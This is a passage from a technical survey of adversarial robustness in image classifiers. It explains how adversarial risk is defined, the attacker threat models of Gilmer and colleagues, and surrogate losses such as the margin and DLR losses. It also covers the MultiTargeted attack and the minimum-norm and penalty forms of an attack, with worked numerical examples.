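| 0.78, 0.50; 0.40, 0.70 | right | left | no error | no error | error | no error |

In the second version, the right column really is brighter, and the classifier changes its answer to match. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions still count the new answer as an error. In the third version, the right column is also brighter, but the classifier keeps its original answer, as the MNIST classifiers did. Only the error-region definition counts this as an error. The other two definitions agree in every version because the classifier labeled the original image correctly, and they can differ when it does not.

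The min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues compares the output with the original label $y$, so it follows the corrupted-instance definition. A perfect classifier always has zero error-region risk, but it can have high adversarial risk under the corrupted-instance definition, because when a perturbation changes the true label, the classifier gives the new, correct label, which counts as an error.

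The definitions can also give different measures of robustness for an imperfect model. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output 1 only if certain bits of the input are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits and the learned rule checks 100. On a random input, about half of those 100 bits are 0, so an attacker has to flip about 50 bits to change the prediction. To cause an error, the attacker can usually just set the true rule's 4 bits to 1, which makes the correct output 1 while the learned rule still outputs 0. Diochnos and colleagues prove that this kind of attack needs at most 5 flips on average.

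They recommend the error-region definition, although it requires true labels for inputs that nobody has labelled. The other definitions can serve as approximations. All three agree if the model classifies the original inputs correctly and no admissible perturbation changes the true label.

Suggala and colleagues use their definition to question a supposed conflict between accuracy and robustness. They replace the true label with the answer of a reference classifier $g$, such as a human observer, and define the corrected adversarial risk of a model $f$ as

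$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \\ g(x+\delta) = g(x)}} \ell\big(f(x+\delta), g(x)\big) - \ell\big(f(x), g(x)\big)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This is the share of inputs that the model gets right and an attacker can spoil without changing the reference answer.

Several papers had argued that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Suppose two points with different true labels lie closer together than $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels both correctly must change its answer between them, and the usual definition counts that change as a lack of robustness. The corrected risk removes this conflict, provided that $g$ is as accurate as any classifier can be. The usual definition also causes no conflict if inputs essentially never lie within $\varepsilon$ of a point where the best possible answer is different. Suggala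 and colleagues call this the margin condition.

They illustrated it with points from two squares whose nearest sides are 2 units apart, where 30% of the labels in each square are random noise. Training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations left the ordinary error at 30%, the lowest possible, for budgets up to 1, but larger budgets could raise it. For CIFAR-10, they cited a user study suggesting that the margin condition fails at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, but considered it an open question whether the condition holds at commonly used budgets. The 727 invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues later found suggest that the condition also fails for some images at $8/255$.

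### Five kinds of attacker

A set might preserve every label and still not describe any real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues therefore start with the attacker and distinguish five action spaces, which are the ranges of inputs an attacker may submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input with changes that no person can detect | none found |
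| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input with any changes that keep its content | a pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | any input that looks real to a person | a disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| Content-constrained input | any input that carries a certain kind of content or payload | spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

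In the streaming case, someone rebroadcasts a pay-per-view fight to people who have not paid, and an automated system compares streams with the original to shut down copies. The pirate has to show this particular fight, so the starting point is fixed. But the viewers want to see the fight, so they will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen as long as they can follow it. Pirates already use these tricks, and none of them fall within a small norm ball.

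The last three action spaces do not fit the notation $S(x)$ well, because the attacker does not start from a given $x$. A spammer can write a new advertisement from scratch and does not care how much it resembles any earlier email. For such attackers, one has to define a set of admissible inputs directly.

### Are norm balls a useful exercise?

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random test image and may add a perturbation of limited norm. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues could not connect the rules to any specific security concern. Of their five action spaces, the closest to these rules is the indistinguishable perturbation, the only one for which they found no convincing real case.

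The examples in the papers did not persuade them either. In a popular one, an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. The attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. An attacker can also submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences made this attack easier because they increased the error rate on ordinary images.

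Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that the norm-ball threat model is "highly limited" but defend its use. Robustness in a small ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but a model that fails in the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. The ball also gives researchers an exact claim to test, so they can compare defences and refute false claims. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, likewise call robustness in the ball a minimal requirement for using models where security is critical.

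The argument that robustness in the ball is necessary holds if the realistic set contains the ball, since enlarging a set can only help the attacker. The pirate's set contains the ball, because the pirate can alter single pixels as well as crop the picture. But the set may not contain the ball if the attacker puts stickers on a road sign and can't control the exact pixel values the camera records. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a norm ball assumes complete control over the model's input.

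Researchers had also hoped that methods developed for norm balls would help against other attacks. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best methods simply trained for the chosen ball, and the gains did not seem to carry over to other threat models. The classifier Croce and Hein tested fits that description, since it was robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations but almost helpless against $\ell_1$ ones. Mangal and colleagues are more hopeful, and see growing evidence that robustness in the ball brings other benefits. Norm balls seem well suited to comparing methods, but a good score is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who has other options.

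### Sets based on similarity

One alternative is to use a perceptual distance, which measures how similar two images look by comparing the internal representations a neural network computes for them. DreamSim, which Muthukumar and colleagues treat as the best of these distances, was trained on a large collection of human similarity judgements. It assigns a small distance between many blurred or noisy photographs and their originals, even when the pixel values differ greatly.

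But a perceptual distance is itself a neural network, so it is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. An attacker may find an image that looks quite different from $x$ to a person but is close to $x$ under the network's distance. Projection is also difficult, because the set of images within a given DreamSim distance has an irregular shape, and the usual methods are slow and only approximate the nearest allowed image. Finally, for tasks where even experts struggle to judge how similar two inputs are, there may be no human judgements to learn from.

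The threat function that Muthukumar and colleagues propose needs no learned distance, because it measures movement towards training images with other labels. For each class other than that of $x$, they select 50 representative training images. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, therefore gives 49,950 directions for each input. The threat of a perturbation is

$$d(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle,\, 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{x} - x}{\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}$$

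where $\tilde{x}$ runs over the selected images and $\langle \delta, u \rangle$ is the distance that $\delta$ moves $x$ towards $\tilde{x}$. Moving halfway to one of these images gives a threat of at least 1, the natural limit for the set. The factor of one half is a rule of thumb, since the true label presumably changes somewhere before $\tilde{x}$.

For the four-pixel image, suppose the only selected image with the label "right" has 0.4 and 0.7 in the top row and 0.5 and 0.6 in the bottom row. Darkening the four-pixel image's left column by 0.05 and brightening its right column by 0.05 gives a threat of 0.5. Brightening all four pixels by 0.05 gives a threat of zero, although the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the same. When the first perturbation grows to 0.1, the threat reaches 1 and, in this example, the two columns become equally bright.

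The admissible set is convex, so an attack can project onto it exactly, or shrink the perturbation, which is faster. If we knew all the true labels, we could replace half the distance to $\tilde{x}$ with the exact distance at which the label changes, and consider every dangerous direction. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier would then be fully robust at a limit of 1, so robustness and correctness would never conflict. The practical version lacks this guarantee because it uses only the selected images. It assigns zero threat to any perturbation that points away from all of them, however large the perturbation is.

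On ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues measured the threat of 150 common corruptions, such as blur, noise, compression and snow at various strengths, and of perturbations that replace an image with one from another class. Many of the corruptions had as large an $\ell_\infty$ norm as the replacements, so no $\ell_\infty$ budget could admit those corruptions and exclude the replacements. A single limit on the new threat function, or on DreamSim, excluded the replacements and admitted most of the corruptions. This test is fairly easy, however, because replacing the whole image is a much cruder change than turning a 3 into a 5.

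They also tested six robust ImageNet classifiers on perturbations that satisfied both an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $16/255$ and the new threat limit. Adding the threat limit raised accuracy under attack from 25% to 32% for the most robust classifier and from 4% to 17% for the least robust. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack could not have fallen, since the set was smaller, but the attack they used was also weaker. Muthukumar and colleagues ran AutoAttack for the $\ell_\infty$ ball and projected its results onto the new set, which can undo the change that fooled the classifier. They note that attacks designed for the new set would often give lower accuracy.

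### Sets that preserve function

An attacker may change anything about a malware program as long as it still runs and does its damage, so resemblance to the original hardly matters. If $x$ is a malicious program, the admissible set consists of all programs that still deliver the attacker's payload. These programs are all malicious by definition, so the true label cannot change, and the set also matches what a real attacker can do.

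At least two of the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues discuss used an $\ell_0$ ball instead. The malware detector represents each program as a list of features, and the attacker may change only a few of them. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves this way. Some already encrypt the payload and generate a different decryption routine for each copy, which can change many features at once. Small changes to the list can also be impossible in practice if no working program has the resulting features.

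The functional definition is harder to use than a norm. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, and there is no obvious way to project a broken program onto the nearest working one. An attack can instead use changes known to preserve behaviour, such as adding code that never runs, but it then searches only part of the set. How hard the changes are to make also matters. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an imperfect malware detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to alter.

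## Objectives for untargeted and targeted attacks

The admissible set fixes which changes the attacker may make. The objective ranks them, by giving each perturbation a number that the attacker wants to make as large or as small as possible. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, so the natural choice is the loss with respect to the true label $y$. If $f(x+\delta)$ stands for the list of logits that the model computes for the perturbed input, the attacker looks for

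$$\delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S(x)} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

A targeted attacker wants the model to output one particular class $t$, and looks for

$$\delta^* \in \arg\min_{\delta \in S(x)} L(f(x+\delta),\, t)$$

A loss is small when the model's output fits the label used to compute it. An untargeted attacker therefore maximizes the loss on $y$ to worsen the fit, while a targeted attacker minimizes the loss on $t$ to improve it. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) expresses both goals through a set of accepted labels, which contains only $t$ for a targeted attack and every label except $y$ for an untargeted attack.

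The formulas use "$\in$" instead of "$=$" because arg max is the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum, and there may be many. For example, the 0–1 loss is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so every admissible perturbation that fools the model is a maximiser, and the attacker needs only one. If none of them fools the model, every admissible perturbation, including the zero perturbation, has a loss of 0 and is a maximiser. An attacker who has found a maximiser therefore still has to check whether it fools the model.

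### Untargeted attacks as a series of targeted ones

If the model outputs a class other than $y$ for $x+\delta$, then $\delta$ is both a successful untargeted perturbation and a successful targeted perturbation for that class. So an untargeted attack on $x$ can succeed exactly when a targeted attack can succeed for at least one wrong class.

An attacker can replace one untargeted search with a targeted search for every wrong class, which takes 9 searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner considered only targeted attacks for this reason, and described an untargeted attack as "a more efficient (and often less accurate) method" of running all the targeted ones and taking the closest result. The size of the perturbation depends heavily on the target class. With their best objective on MNIST, the average perturbation had a Euclidean length of 1.9 for the easiest target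 class and 6.0 for the hardest, so a model that withstands attacks aimed at one class may still be vulnerable to attacks aimed at another.

There is also a geometric reason to split the problem up, which Chan's lecture slides *Adversarial Attack* (2020) explain for linear classifiers. The inputs that such a classifier assigns to class $t$ form a convex region, so a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The inputs assigned to all classes other than $y$, taken together, usually do not form a convex region. If class $y$ occupies a strip through the middle of the input space, the inputs assigned to other classes lie on both sides of the strip, and a search that heads towards one side will not find those on the other.

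### Surrogate losses

The 0–1 loss describes what an attacker wants, but gives a gradient-based search nothing to follow. In the four-pixel example, it is 0 for every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation smaller than 0.027, and its gradient there is zero. The attacker cannot tell from it whether a small change has brought the model any closer to an error. Attacks therefore optimise a surrogate loss, which changes gradually as the input changes. The usual one is cross-entropy, which in terms of the logits is

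$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives the true class.

In training, cross-entropy is a safe replacement for the 0–1 loss because a value below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees a correct answer, since the true class then has a probability above one half. An untargeted attacker needs the opposite guarantee, that a large loss means a wrong answer. This holds with two classes, where a loss above 0.69 means the other class has a probability above one half. But with $K > 2$ classes, the true class can be the most likely one with a probability barely above $1/K$, so the loss of a correct answer can approach $\ln K$, which is 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A loss between 0.69 and $\ln K$ therefore does not determine whether the model is right.

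Suppose there are three classes, the first is the true one, and the attacker can reach two points:

| Probabilities | Prediction | 0–1 loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | correct | 0 | 1.08 |
| 0.49, 0.51, 0.00 | wrong | 1 | 0.71 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the harmless point and misses the misclassified one. This is a small case of an example in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023), where the loss at the harmless point grows without limit as the number of classes increases, while the loss at the misclassified point stays near 0.69.

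A targeted attacker can make the same mistake in reverse. If the second class is the target, the probabilities (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) mean success and (0.51, 0.49, 0.00) mean failure. But the cross-entropy with respect to the target is 1.08 for the success and 0.71 for the failure, so an attacker who minimises it chooses the failure. The targeted attacker does have the advantage that a loss below 0.69 guarantees success, because the target then has more than half the probability.

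The mismatch also occurs in real networks. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) shows two perturbed versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, both with a budget of $8/255$. In one, the true class has a probability of 30% and the runner-up 20%, so the attack fails even though the cross-entropy is 1.196. In the other, the true class has 35% but another class has 57%, so the attack succeeds with a lower cross-entropy of 1.057.

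A better search would not cure this, because the fault lies in the objective. Robey and colleagues demonstrate it with a linear classifier that has two inputs and the logits

$$z_1 = -x_2, \qquad z_2 = -x_1, \qquad z_3 = x_1$$

The input is $(0, -1)$, the true class is class 1, and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.8. The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy in the ball is $(0, 0.8)$. It lowers the true logit from 1 to 0.2 and leaves the other two at 0, so the classifier still predicts class 1, with a loss of about 0.97. The perturbation $(0.57, 0.57)$ lowers the true logit only to 0.43, but it also raises $z_3$ to 0.57, so the classifier misclassifies the input with a loss of about 0.92. The lower-loss perturbation can succeed where the other fails because cross-entropy depends on the total probability of the wrong classes, but an error requires one wrong class to overtake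 the true one.

An attack can check the 0–1 loss after every step and keep any perturbation that succeeds. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) includes this check in its general procedure. The check helps only if the search passes through a successful perturbation before ending at a harmless one.

### Comparing the true class with its strongest rival

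The margin loss removes the mismatch for a single input. It is the difference between the highest wrong logit and the true one:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

Ignoring ties, the margin loss is positive when the model is wrong and negative when it is right. In the table above, it is −0.03 at the harmless point and +0.04 at the misclassified one. If the highest margin loss in $S(x)$ is positive, the perturbation that reaches it fools the model, and if it is negative, no admissible perturbation does. Robey and colleagues prove this for any model, linear or not.

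Robey and colleagues conclude that attacker and defender should optimise different quantities. In the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, both use the same loss $L$. Robey and colleagues keep cross-entropy for the defender, who needs an upper bound to minimise, and use the margin for the attacker. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained this way reached about the same peak robustness as those trained in the standard way, but lost much less of it later in training.

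A loss may be hard to optimize even if its sign correctly shows whether an attack has succeeded. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for targeted attacks, including the margin between logits and the margin between probabilities, which both have this property. On MNIST, attacks using the logit margin always succeeded. Attacks using the probability margin succeeded for only 18% to 53% of images when the target was the hardest class, depending on how the attack kept pixels within the brightness range. When a model is confident, a small change in the input barely changes its probabilities, even if it changes its logits.

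Cross-entropy has the same weakness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, write its gradient as

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

If $p_y$ is almost 1, every other probability is almost 0, and all the terms of the gradient are close to zero. A computer may round them to exactly zero. This can happen without any real gain in robustness. Multiplying all the weights of the four-pixel classifier by 1,000 would leave every prediction the same, but the true class would lead by 600 instead of 0.6, and the gradient would round to zero in single-precision arithmetic. Croce and Hein observed this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where the gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value and a standard attack on cross-entropy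 achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the same attack much more effective.

The margin loss does not fade in this way, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR loss, which divides the margin by another difference between logits:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

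Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest, so the loss needs at least three classes. Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the loss. The table shows what happens to the three losses when logits of 3, 2 and 1, where 3 belongs to the true class, are multiplied by ten.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
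|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.41 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 30, 20, 10 | 0.00005 | −10 | −0.5 |

For a correctly classified input, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. It is −1 when the second- and third-highest logits are equal, and approaches 0 as the second-highest logit approaches the highest while the third remains lower. Maximising the loss therefore favours raising the logit of a single rival class, which is what an error requires.

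For a targeted attack, the numerator becomes $z_t - z_y$. The denominator has to change too, because the loss would otherwise stay at −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third. Croce and Hein replace $z_{\pi_3}$ with the average of the third and fourth highest logits.

On 43 models trained to withstand $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, attacks using the same search method reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with the DLR loss. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the choice of loss alone made a difference of more than five percentage points. Although the margin and DLR losses were close on average, on individual models the margin loss did up to 21% worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5% better. On models trained for $\ell_2$ perturbations, all three losses gave similar results.

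Averaging any of these losses is not a safe way to rank models. Suppose the highest margin loss for model A is −0.01 on each of 100 images, while for model B it is +0.01 on 99 images and −10 on the last. Model A withstands attack on every image and model B on only one, yet B has the lower average loss, −0.09 against −0.01. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a loss always ranks models by their worst-case error only if it is a positive multiple of the 0–1 loss plus a constant that may depend on the label. They also show that for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss, a model with perfect robust accuracy can score worse than one whose robust accuracy is close to zero. An evaluator can use a surrogate loss to find the perturbations, but should then rank models by how many errors they make.

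### Trying each target in turn

With the margin loss, the best perturbation is the right one, but a gradient search may not reach it. Consider an input that the attacker can change along a single line, with a position $u$ between −1 and 1. The true class is 0 and the logits are

$$z_0 = 1, \qquad z_1 = 0.8u, \qquad z_2 = -1.2u$$

The margin loss is $\max(0.8u, -1.2u) - 1$. Its graph is a lopsided V with its lowest point at $u = 0$. The loss is −0.2 at $u = 1$, so class 1 never scores higher than the true class. It rises to +0.2 at $u = -1$, where class 2 has the highest score.

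An attacker who starts at a random position and moves uphill goes right from any positive start and left from any negative one. Moving right fails and moving left succeeds, so the attack works half the time. With two independent random starts, it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$. The lowest point of cross-entropy is at about $u = 0.20$, so a single start with that loss succeeds about 60% of the time.

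Now the attacker targets the wrong classes one at a time. For class 1, the objective is $z_1 - z_0 = 0.8u - 1$, which reaches its maximum of -0.2 at $u = 1$ and so stays negative. For class 2, it is $z_2 - z_0 = -1.2u - 1$, which reaches its maximum of +0.2 at $u = -1$. Both objectives are linear in $u$, so each search reaches its maximum from any starting point, and the second always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called MultiTargeted. An ordinary attack restarts from new random points with the same loss, whereas MultiTargeted picks a new wrong class $t$ at each restart and maximises $z_t - z_y$. It is still an untargeted attack. A positive value means that $t$ has a higher logit than the true class, although some other class may have an even higher one and become the prediction.

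MultiTargeted provably finds the best perturbation if the model is linear, $S(x)$ is convex and the attack tries every wrong class. In a linear model, each difference $z_t - z_y$ is a linear function of the input, and a linear function on a convex set has no local maxima below the global maximum, so an uphill search can't get stuck. The margin loss is the largest of these differences, and taking the largest of several linear functions produces valleys like the one at $u = 0$, where the search ends on whichever side it started. The model only needs to be linear within $S(x)$.

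To measure how often ordinary restarts miss, Gowal and colleagues ran a million trials with random linear classifiers. Each classifier had one input and three classes, with weights and constants drawn between −1 and 1, and the attacker could move the input by up to 1. When a successful perturbation existed, an ordinary attack with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time, while MultiTargeted always did. All of the ordinary attack's failures occurred when only one of the two wrong classes could overtake the true one. In those cases it succeeded 92.39% of the time.

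The difference is small in this experiment, but it is likely to matter more for good classifiers. Gowal and colleagues added classes and found that ordinary restarts did worse the fewer wrong classes were within reach. A robust model leaves few within reach, so the ordinary attack is least reliable on the models an evaluator most needs to measure accurately.

The guarantee does not extend to all deep networks, or even to linear models if $S(x)$ is not convex. Gowal and colleagues construct two nearly identical non-convex cases, one where the ordinary attack does better and one where MultiTargeted does. Robustly trained networks often behave almost linearly near an input, which may be why MultiTargeted did better on the CIFAR-10 models they tested. A well-tuned ordinary attack did slightly better on a less linear MNIST model.

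This theorem and the one by Robey and colleagues cover different steps. Splitting the margin loss into one problem per target is exact for any model if the attacker solves each problem. Linearity and convexity ensure that a simple uphill search solves them.

### Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations

All the objectives so far fix a budget. The minimum-norm form, which Szegedy and co-authors used, instead minimises the size of the perturbation. For an untargeted attack, it is

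$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_j z_j(x+\delta) \ne y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

For a targeted attack, the first condition becomes $\arg\max_j z_j(x+\delta) = t$. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, treats the two forms as different solutions to a problem with two competing aims, a confident error and a small perturbation. The attacker usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

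The two forms return different perturbations. In the four-pixel example with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, the fixed-budget attack uses the whole budget and puts the wrong class ahead by 0.5. The minimum-norm attack stops at about 0.027, where the two classes are almost level. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, note that maximising the loss helps perturbations transfer between models. They combine the two forms by looking for the smallest successful perturbation inside a fixed ball.

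The minimum-norm and fixed-budget forms agree on whether a model withstands a given budget if they use the same norm, brightness range and definition of success. Let $r$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A fixed-budget attack can succeed if $r \le \varepsilon$, because that perturbation is in the ball, but not if $r > \varepsilon$, because every perturbation in the ball is then too small to cause an error. We can therefore use $r$ to determine whether the model withstands any budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack tests only one. Cinà and colleagues likewise count a minimum-norm attack as successful at budget $\varepsilon$ if the perturbation it returns has size at most $\varepsilon$. The median size of these perturbations is then the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images.

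This reasoning assumes that each attack finds the true optimum. If a minimum-norm attack returns a perturbation of size 0.04, the model certainly fails at a budget of 0.04, but it may also fail at 0.03.

A smallest successful perturbation may not exist. In the four-pixel example, the attacker must overcome a lead of 0.6 and can gain 22 per unit of budget, so the two logits are equal at a budget of exactly $0.6/22 = 0.02727\ldots$. If the model breaks ties in favor of the true class, the attack fails at this budget but succeeds at any larger one. Successful perturbations can then have sizes arbitrarily close to 0.02727… but never equal to it. This limit is the infimum of the sizes. When no successful perturbation has size equal to the infimum $r$, the fixed-budget attack succeeds for $\varepsilon > r$ but not for $\varepsilon = r$.

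One remedy is to count ties as errors, as Zhang and colleagues and Le and colleagues do. If the logits change continuously with the input, the limiting perturbation then counts as a success, and the minimum exists as long as some error is possible. Another remedy is to require the wrong class to lead by some fixed amount. The problem does not arise for real image files, because there are only finitely many of them, so one of the successful perturbations must be the smallest.

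### The penalty form

The minimum-norm form is awkward for a gradient search because its main condition either holds or does not. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a penalty. They choose a function $g$ that is zero once the attack has succeeded and positive before that, and solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| + c\, g(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The constant $c$ sets the price of failure. Their preferred choice for a targeted attack is

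$$g = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\right)$$

which is the amount by which the target class still trails. A tie counts as success.

In the four-pixel example, a perturbation of $\ell_\infty$ size $s$ can reduce the lead of "left" to $0.6 - 22s$. The attacker therefore minimises

$$s + c \cdot \max(0.6 - 22s,\; 0)$$

Increasing $s$ by a small amount raises the norm term by that amount and lowers the penalty term by $22c$ times as much. If $c$ is below $1/22 \approx 0.045$, the reduction is too small to offset the increase, and the best choice is to leave the image unchanged. If $c$ is above $1/22$, the best choice is the minimum-norm answer, $s = 0.02727\ldots$. The attacker has no reason to go further because the penalty stops at zero. If it could become negative, any $c$ above $1/22$ would push the perturbation well past the point where the attack succeeds.

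Carlini and Wagner state that there is always some $c$ for which the penalty form and the minimum-norm form have the same solution. Chan's slides also present the fixed-budget, minimum-norm and penalty forms as equivalent once the attacker has tuned their parameters. In general, this requires the penalty to fall steeply enough as the perturbation nears success. Suppose the penalty for a perturbation of size $s$ is $(1-s)^2$ up to $s = 1$ and zero beyond it. The minimum-norm solution is $s = 1$. The penalty form gives $s = 1 - 1/(2c)$ for $c > 1/2$, which is always below 1, and no perturbation for smaller $c$. Near $s = 1$, the weighted penalty falls more slowly than the perturbation size grows, so increasing $c$ brings the attack arbitrarily close to success without reaching it.

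The attacker has to find a suitable $c$ by trial. When Carlini and Wagner varied it from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, attacks rarely succeeded below 0.1. Above 1 they always succeeded, but with larger perturbations than necessary, because the search reduced the penalty quickly without keeping the perturbation small. They therefore used binary search to find the smallest $c$ that produces a successful attack. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they found with any $c$, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

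## The worst-case adversary and when it can be computed exactly

Carlini and Wagner could compare each perturbation only with the best one they had found, which may not have been the best one possible. The worst-case adversary is an idealised attacker who always finds the best one possible. Formally, it is a function $A^*$ that takes an input and its label and returns a maximiser of the loss:

$$A^*(x, y) \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

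This definition gives the adversary four advantages. It knows the model's parameters and the true label of every input. It chooses its perturbation after the defender has fixed $\theta$. It has unlimited computing power. It can also choose a different perturbation for each input rather than one universal perturbation. Removing any of these advantages cannot raise the loss that an attacker reaches, so a guarantee against the worst-case adversary covers every attacker confined to the same set.

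### Adversarial risk and worst-case risk

Adversarial risk is the average loss that the worst-case adversary causes. The defender minimises this risk in the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. With the 0–1 loss, adversarial risk is one minus the robust accuracy.

Despite its name, the worst-case adversary does not look for the worst input of all. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, separate two quantities:

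$$\text{worst-case risk} = \sup_{(x,y)\in \text{supp}(\mathcal{D})} L(\theta, x, y), \qquad \text{adversarial risk} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sup_{x' \in N_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here $\text{supp}(\mathcal{D})$ contains every input and label that can occur, and $N_\varepsilon(x)$ contains the inputs that can occur within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The "sup" is the smallest number that no value exceeds, which is the maximum when one exists.

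If a classifier misclassifies even one possible photograph, its worst-case risk under the 0–1 loss is 1, while its adversarial risk may be close to 0. Worst-case risk is the right measure when even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable, but nobody can compute it for a realistic task, because that would require searching the whole input space and knowing the true label of every input, which is what the model is supposed to learn. Adversarial risk requires only labelled examples and a perturbation budget small enough that the true label stays the same within it.

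Uesato and colleagues point out that adversarial risk is a lower bound on worst-case risk, because their $N_\varepsilon(x)$ excludes inputs that never occur. The norm balls used in most papers include such inputs, so the bound can fail. For example, a model that correctly classifies every photograph a camera could take, but misclassifies slightly altered versions of them, has a worst-case risk of 0 and may have an adversarial risk of 1.

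### When a best perturbation exists

A continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum. A norm ball that includes its boundary is closed and bounded, and restricting it to the allowed brightness range keeps it so. The usual networks and surrogate losses are continuous, so a worst-case perturbation exists. The 0–1 loss is not continuous, but it also reaches its maximum because it takes only two values.

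If the size of the perturbation must be strictly less than $\varepsilon$, a best perturbation may not exist. In the four-pixel example, the attacker could always do better by moving closer to the limit.

Adversarial risk is defined as the average of the worst-case loss, but this loss could in principle vary so erratically with $x$ that it has no average. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, note that the worst-case loss can fail the usual condition for an average to exist (Borel measurability) even if the classifier satisfies it. They prove that a weaker condition always holds and is enough for the average to exist.

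### An exact formula for linear models

A linear two-class model computes the score $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight for each input value. It predicts class $+1$ if the score is positive and class $-1$ if it is negative. With the true label $y$ also written as $+1$ or $-1$, the margin $m = y\,(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the model is right. The margin loss is $-m$.

A perturbation changes the margin from $m$ to $m + y\, w \cdot \delta$, so the adversary wants the second term to be as negative as possible. Hölder's inequality limits how far it can go:

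$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Some $\delta$ of every size reaches this limit, so the worst margin in the ball is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(m + y\, w \cdot \delta\big) = m - \varepsilon\, \|w\|_q$$

The norm $\|w\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are duals of each other, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual.

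Suppose $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, the true label is $+1$, the margin is 1.2 and the budget is 0.4, with no limit on brightness.

| Ball | Dual norm of $w$ | Best perturbation | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 3.5 | (−0.4, 0.4, −0.4) | −0.2 |
| $\ell_2$ | 2.29 | (−0.35, 0.17, −0.09) | 0.28 |
| $\ell_1$ | 2 | (−0.4, 0, 0) | 0.4 |

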